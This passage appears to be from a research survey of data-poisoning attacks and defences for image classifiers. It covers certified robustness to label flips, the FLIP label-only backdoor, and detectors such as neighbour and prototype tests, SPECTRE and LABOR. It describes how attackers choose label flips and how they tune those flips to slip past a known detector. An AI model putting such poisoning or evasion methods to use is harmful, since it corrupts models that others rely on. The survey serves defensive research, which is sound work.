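Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a picture, 620 for "dress" and 300 for "shirt", and ties go to "dress". An attacker who turns 160 votes from "dress" to "shirt" only produces a tie at 460, so the prediction is still "dress" and r is 160. This method requires training 1,000 classifiers, each with a thousandth of the labels. They can still share features learned from all the pictures, because an attacker who only flips labels hasn't changed the pictures.

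The method in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) predicts the class that would win a vote among classifiers trained on many versions of the dataset, each with randomly flipped labels. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a limited number of deliberate flips can't change the result. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, this method is limited to linear classifiers.

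Both methods underestimate how many flips a model can withstand, because they use only the votes. The calculation with 1,000 classifiers assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a vote, which is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) derived the first exact certificates for sufficiently wide neural networks, which give the true number of flips instead of a lower bound. But these certificates take so much computation that they are practical only for a few hundred training examples.

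Mohgaonkar and colleagues made exact certificates fast enough for standard image datasets and combined them with voting. For each classifier, they calculate how many flips it takes to change its vote to each of the other classes, then find the fewest flips that would change the overall result. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2 for "dress" and changing any vote takes 40 flips. The simple formula certifies the prediction against only 3 flips. But an attacker has to change four votes, which takes 160 flips, so the prediction is safe against 159. On CIFAR-10, ten classifiers certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 classifiers under the simple formula.

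These exact results apply to idealised, infinitely wide networks. For ordinary networks, the researchers had to use looser bounds on each classifier. The guarantee also covers only changes to labels, so it doesn't apply to the altered inputs in most backdoor attacks, in Koh and colleagues' experiments or in the malware study. A certificate is useful only if r is at least as large as the number of labels flipped, so a guarantee against 160 flips doesn't cover the 500 flipped labels on heeled sandals.

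*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* contrasts FLORAL, which trains on deliberately poisoned labels, with an older correction for wrong labels. The older method assumes that each label is equally likely to flip, independently of the others, but an attacker need not flip labels this way. FLORAL's selection of harmful labels adds computation to every training run, but the defender needs only one model instead of an ensemble. FLORAL is meant for attacks without triggers, so it doesn't replace a defence against backdoors. Mohgaonkar and colleagues group adversarial training with sanitisation as approaches that often rely on heuristics and can fail when an attacker adapts to them.

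## Choosing a judging model that the poison has not shaped

A judging model usually learns from the dataset it checks, so an attacker's wrong labels can mislead it even with cross-validation. A defender could instead use a model that learned to recognise pictures without any of the dataset's labels.

### A backdoor made only of labels

FLIP, a label-only backdoor attack by Jha and colleagues, changed 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 (2%). A network trained on the altered labels classified 99.4% of truck pictures with the trigger as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

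The attacker first trains networks on data with an ordinary backdoor, where some pictures carry the trigger, and saves copies of the networks during training. The attacker then searches for labels that would push a new network along the same training path using only clean pictures, and changes the labels where the search result most strongly favours a wrong class. The choice of pictures matters a great deal, since relabelling 1,000 randomly chosen pictures from the source class gave an attack success rate of only about 16%.

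FLIP's poison consists entirely of wrong labels. No training picture contains the trigger, so a filter that searches the pictures for one will find nothing. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023), for example, flags a picture if smoothing it changes a network's output a lot, because this tends to happen more with poisoned pictures. A detector of wrong labels should have a good chance of finding FLIP's poison, provided the judging model is sound.

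### The same test on different features

Dey and Islam used FLIP to test how much the judging model matters. They flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels (3%) in each of four attacks: truck to deer, dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck. The dog-to-cat attack, for example, was meant to make a model classify a dog with the trigger as a cat. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture.

They then ran the same tests on the features of different networks. Features are the numbers a network uses to describe a picture, and pictures that look alike to the network have similar features. For dog to cat, the AUROC of the neighbour test, which counts how many of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours carry a different label, was:

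- 0.546, barely above chance, with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels;
- 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image encoder that had never seen the dataset's labels and that Dey and Islam kept frozen, meaning that they did not train it further;
- 0.995 with features from a network trained on the clean labels.

The third result is a control, and it indicates that the poisoned labels must have caused the failure. The clean-label network had the same design and training pictures as the poisoned one, with only the labels changed, and its features worked almost perfectly. Without this control, the first two results could mean that small networks trained on labels produce poor features for this task, because DINOv2 is much larger than the poisoned network and learned from many more pictures. The control isn't a usable defence, since anyone who has the clean labels doesn't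 need to look for wrong ones.

Jha and colleagues had already seen that, as training proceeds, the pictures with flipped labels move towards the target class in the network's features. By the end, a dog labelled "cat" has many neighbours also labelled "cat", so the neighbour test is unlikely to flag it.

Dey and Islam took the poisoned features from a network that had trained for 200 passes, long enough to fit its labels closely. An early checkpoint might have done better, as it did with accidental errors. They also didn't test features from cross-validation, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap a defender could close without an outside encoder.

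They did test the simplest score, the loss on each given label, on the finished network. This score ranks pictures in the same order as self-confidence. Its AUROC was 0.893 for truck to deer and 0.757 for dog to cat. A defender who used it to catch 90% of the flipped labels would also delete 14,382 correctly labelled pictures in the first case and 29,393 in the second, more than half the dataset. This test is harsh on Müller and Markert's score, because their tool limits memorisation.

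### Comparing a picture with the average of its class

The prototype test compares each picture with the average of every class. It scales the features of each picture to length 1, averages them over all the pictures that carry a label, and scales the average to length 1 as well. The result is the prototype of that class. For picture i with given label y:

score(i) = the largest cos(fᵢ, μ_c) over all classes c − cos(fᵢ, μ_y)

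Here fᵢ denotes the picture's features, μ_c is the prototype of class c, and cos is cosine similarity. Suppose a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", and its similarity is 0.70 to the dog prototype, 0.55 to the cat prototype, and lower to all the others. Its score is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. A picture that is closest to the prototype of its own label scores zero.

The prototypes come from the given labels, so the poison affects them too. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,499 of the 1,500 flipped pictures received the label "cat". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 real cats, so nearly a quarter of the pictures labelled "cat" were something else, although only 3% of all labels were wrong. Dey and Islam therefore also tested a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of each class furthest from a first prototype and recomputes the prototype.

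The table shows the AUPRC of the neighbour test and the trimmed prototype test. A random ranking would score 0.03.

| Source of the features | Neighbour test, truck to deer | Neighbour test, dog to cat | Prototype test, truck to deer | Prototype test, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
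| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Network trained on clean labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the poisoned features, both tests performed about equally poorly. With DINOv2, the prototype test was much better, probably because a few hundred mislabelled dogs in one region can outvote the cats around them but only slightly shift the average of 6,500 pictures. So the features matter most, as Dey and Islam argue, but the test matters too once the features are good.

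### What protection costs

Jha and colleagues tested three existing defences against FLIP and recommended SPECTRE. SPECTRE builds on the idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that when a class is poisoned, the pictures with that label form a large clean group and a small mislabelled one. If the averages of the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within them, a standard matrix calculation can find the direction that separates them. Earlier methods of this type needed a lot of poison to produce a clear signal. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) strengthens the signal by first estimating how the clean pictures vary, using statistics that a small share of poison can't distort much.

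SPECTRE looks for the second group in the features of a model trained on the poisoned data. In Jha and colleagues' tests with 1,500 flipped labels and the wave trigger, SPECTRE cut attack success to 1.7%, while the other two defences left it at about 79% and 86%. Features from a poisoned model can therefore still be useful for defence, although the neighbour test fails on them.

Dey and Islam reproduced this result and measured how much data the deletions removed. SPECTRE normally uses the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to delete, but a defender doesn't know that number or which class is poisoned. Dey and Islam therefore had it delete 20% of every class. They had the prototype test delete as many pictures as the neighbour test flagged, which was every picture whose label differed from more than half of its neighbours' labels. After each deletion they trained a new network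 on the remaining data. The table gives averages over three training runs and uses the trimmed prototype test on DINOv2 features.

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype test | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
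| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype test | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A network trained on clean labels was 92.6% accurate, so the prototype test recovered most of the accuracy lost to the poison. Some of the remaining attack success does not come from the backdoor, since even the clean network misclassified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, compared with 0.1% of trucks as deer.

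The difference is larger if both defences have to catch 90% of the flipped labels. In the truck-to-deer attack, the prototype test then deletes 69 correctly labelled pictures and SPECTRE deletes 8,555. In the dog-to-cat attack, the prototype test deletes 2,082, while SPECTRE doesn't reach 90% even after deleting half of every class. Much of this gap arises because SPECTRE isn't given the target class. When Dey and Islam gave it that class in the dog-to-cat attack, it caught 83% of the flipped labels and deleted only 1,739 correctly labelled pictures, which is roughly as good as the prototype test.

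The prototype test is also faster, because the defender doesn't have to train a poisoned network first, as SPECTRE requires. Running the small encoder over all 50,000 pictures took about 8% as long as training the final network.

Replacing SPECTRE's features with DINOv2's would not combine the advantages of both. Dey and Islam tried this with activation clustering, a related defence that splits each class into two groups by its features. On pictures labelled "cat", its AUROC fell from 0.903 with the poisoned network's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's. Such defences ignore the labels inside a class and look for an unusual group, which the poisoned network creates when it learns the backdoor. DINOv2 has not learned the backdoor, so its features split the class almost evenly, in a way that had little to do with the poison. An encoder that has never seen the labels helps a test that compares each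 picture with its label, but not necessarily other kinds of test.

### When a better detection score leaves a worse model

Most studies of detectors report only AUROC or AUPRC. Dey and Islam also compared how well different tests protect the final network when each deletes the same number of pictures. The results below are for dog to cat, where each test deleted 2,728 pictures and used DINOv2 features. Confident learning used cross-validated probabilities.

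| Test | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour test, weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototype test | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Prototype test, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

Confident learning had a higher AUROC than either prototype test, yet the attack succeeded more than twice as often after its use. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but a defender who deletes 2,728 pictures uses only the top 5.5% of it.

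The way the prototype test scores pictures probably explains its lower AUROC. In this attack, 92.3% of all pictures scored exactly zero because they were closest to the prototype of their own label. A dog relabelled as a cat also scores zero if it resembles the average cat, so the test can't separate it from the clean pictures that score zero, which lowers AUROC. But the pictures at the top of the list are much more likely to be poisoned, and AUPRC reflects this.

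AUPRC isn't a perfect guide to attack success either. Confident learning and the simple neighbour test had nearly the same AUPRC, but confident learning left attack success 14 points higher. The tests may have missed different flips, and some flips matter more than others. Jha and colleagues found that the flips their search rated highest made a much stronger attack than random ones.

Dey and Islam also point to the smaller reversals in the table, where the similarity-weighted and trimmed versions have a better AUPRC but leave a slightly stronger backdoor. These are less convincing because differences of about three points may be chance. Over three training runs, attack success after the trimmed prototype test averaged 24.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The similarity-weighted reversal is a little more credible because that test also did slightly worse for truck to deer, with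 attack success of 11.4% against 8.6%. The 42-point gap between confident learning and the trimmed prototype test is far too large to be chance, and the gap was even larger for truck to deer, at 51.3% against 0.2%.

They conclude that studies should report what the retrained model does. This is good advice for researchers, but a defender can't follow it fully because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger.

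A defender also has to decide how many pictures to delete, a decision that Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger tried to automate. In these experiments, the neighbour test's rule caught 91.3% of the flipped labels for truck to deer but only 67.7% for dog to cat. Another automatic rule, Otsu's method, sets the cutoff where it best separates the scores into a high and a low group. Applied to the untrimmed prototype scores, it flagged 1,405 pictures for truck to deer, about 94% of them poisoned, and caught 88.3% of the flipped labels. For dog to cat, it flagged 1,630 pictures, about 65% of them poisoned, and caught 70.8% of the flipped labels. These results are promising, but nobody retrained a network after deleting the flagged pictures.

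### Why similar classes are harder

The prototype test almost eliminated the backdoor for the truck-to-deer pair but left about a quarter of the attacks working for the other three pairs. Any reasonable encoder can distinguish a truck labelled "deer" from real deer, but some dogs look like cats, so a dog labelled "cat" is harder to detect. Müller and Markert had found the same difficulty with accidental errors between similar classes in CIFAR-100.

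Dey and Islam measured the similarity with a count. For dog to cat, they counted how many of the 5,000 dogs could be labelled "cat" and still pass the neighbour test, meaning that at least half of their 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "cat". The count needs only the encoder and the clean labels, so they could compute it before running any attack.

| Attack | Dogs, trucks, cats or cars that could pass | AUPRC, prototype test | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, prototype test |
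|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Detection gets worse as the count rises, but the final attack success is almost the same for the last three pairs. The count may therefore indicate whether the test can eliminate a backdoor, but not how much of one will survive. Even the first claim depends on a single pair, because the count is zero for 29 of CIFAR-10's 90 possible pairs and Dey and Islam ran the attack on only one of those. A defender also can't use the count to screen suspicious data, because it requires the clean labels.

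### An attacker who knows the test

So far, the attacker has chosen labels without considering the defence. Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code. This attacker still used FLIP to find useful flips, but kept only those that scored below a chosen limit.

When the attacker relabelled dogs as cats, the prototype test found only 1.4% of the flips designed to evade it, while the neighbour test found 58.5% of them. The neighbour test is also harder to evade, because its scores are so coarse that an attacker has little room for small adjustments. With the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could find 579 flips that passed the prototype test but only 5 that passed the neighbour test.

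In a further experiment, each test deleted 5% of the data. Against flips designed to evade the prototype test, the neighbour test caught 45.0% and the prototype test caught 28.4%. After retraining, attack success was 22.2% with the neighbour test and 24.2% with the prototype test, a difference that could easily be chance over three runs. Dey and Islam infer that catching more poison stops helping beyond some point.

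That conclusion may be too general. Deletion reduced attack success by only 4 to 5 points in this experiment, so the evasive attack must have succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence, compared with 94.7% for the original. Avoiding suspicious flips had already removed most of the backdoor's effect, which left less for deletion to remove. In Jha and colleagues' truck-to-deer attack, cutting the number of flips from 1,000 to 500 lowered success only from 99.4% to 87.2%, but cutting it to 150 lowered success to 12.4%. An attacker who uses fewer flips keeps the best ones, so this isn't the same as a defender removing some, but it suggests that removing the last few hundred can matter more than removing the first.

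An attacker relabelling trucks as deer had almost no way to evade the neighbour test. When each flipped truck had to have at least half of its neighbours labelled "deer", attack success fell from 99.9% to 0.2% before the defender deleted anything.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The attacker could choose which examples to mislabel but not which wrong label to give them, and did not rerun FLIP's search to account for the defence. A stronger attacker might find label flips that are both effective and hard to detect.

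### Encoders for unfamiliar data

Dey and Islam tested one dataset, one type of network and one poisoning rate. They also tried a second trigger, a small patch in one corner, but their version of the attack succeeded only 32% of the time, so they drew no conclusions about defences from it.

A more serious limit is that DINOv2's training had already covered this kind of picture. Giving each CIFAR-10 picture the most common label among its neighbours in DINOv2's features is right 96.3% of the time. The encoder might not group medical scans or factory inspection pictures nearly as well, and then neither test would work well.

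For unfamiliar data, a defender can train an encoder on the suspect pictures without using their labels. *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022) does this with SimCLR. SimCLR trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. A small trigger hardly changes what a picture shows, so a poisoned picture's features should stay close to those of other pictures in its true class. The method then rejects every picture whose label differs from the most common label among its neighbours.

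Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pictures that carried a patch trigger and a wrong label. The filter removed 96.8% of them, along with about 11% of the clean pictures. Yet the retrained network still assigned the attacker's label to 68.9% of test pictures with the trigger, because the 32 remaining poisoned pictures were enough to keep the backdoor working.

They then returned a rejected picture to the training set if its neighbours agreed strongly enough on another class, and gave it that class's label. This reduced attack success to 4.2%, and accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 94.2% without any defence. Relabelling worked because the returned pictures still carried the trigger, so the network was trained on the trigger with many correct labels and learned that it doesn't indicate the attacker's class.

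Dey and Islam only deleted pictures, but they suggest relabelling as a next step. Relabelling may help less against FLIP. When training pictures contain the trigger, correcting their labels can teach the network to ignore it, but no training picture in FLIP contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues left label flipping to future work.

### Asking a person to name the groups

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, describe LABOR, which needs a person but very little of their time. It works in four steps:

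1. Train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Sort the same examples into as many groups as there are classes, without using the labels.
3. Have a person look at fewer than 20 examples from each group and name the group after the most common class.
4. Remove every example for which the name of its group differs from the classifier's prediction.

A poisoned sneaker labelled "coat" should fall into the sneaker group, but a classifier trained on the poison predicts "coat". LABOR therefore benefits from memorisation, which usually causes trouble, because the better the classifier has fitted the wrong label, the more clearly its prediction disagrees with the group.

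A person can name a group by looking at a few of its examples. If 80% of the group belongs to one class, a random sample of 15 has a 99.6% chance of including at least 8 from that class. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the person looks at 150 pictures instead of 50,000.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by a patch trigger, LABOR reduced attack success from 99.67% to 11.70%, while accuracy fell only from 93.01% to 92.70%. It removed 5,253 pictures. At least 4,750 of these were clean and were removed because the grouping placed only about 82.5% of pictures in their true class. It also worked on spoken digits, film reviews and records of network traffic.

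The number of pictures LABOR deletes is sometimes hard to explain. When Luo and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with a different trigger, LABOR removed 5,327 pictures. Attack success fell to 10.13%, so the removed pictures must have included nearly all of the 5,000 poisoned ones and only a few hundred clean ones. The same grouping had rejected more than ten times as many clean pictures at the lower poisoning rate.

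LABOR doesn't find clean-label poison, because the group and the prediction then agree. Luo and colleagues didn't test LABOR against FLIP. It should find a truck labelled "deer", but a dog that looks like a cat may end up in the cat group and go undetected.

A general-purpose model could also do the judging without any training on the dataset, but its lack of exposure to the poisoned labels is of little use if it can't classify the dataset's categories well. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, used a model that handles both pictures and text to classify satellite images, and flagged every image whose label differed from the model's prediction. With 1% of the images poisoned, this found 99.8% of the poisoned images but also flagged half of the clean ones. In a separate test with 20% random label errors, deleting every flagged image lowered the final accuracy from 86.3% to 64.7%.

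Chen and colleagues' own method, MISF, first trains a judge on artificially generated images of each class and a small set of verified examples. It then repeatedly adds images whose labels match the judge's confident predictions and retrains the judge. At the same poisoning rate, it also found 99.8% of the poisoned satellite images but flagged only 3.8% of the clean ones. Even so, about four in five flagged images would be clean. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy after removing accidental errors, but they did not measure attack success after removing poison. A high detection rate is not enough to infer that the attack would fail, since 32 pictures kept a backdoor working in CIFAR-10.
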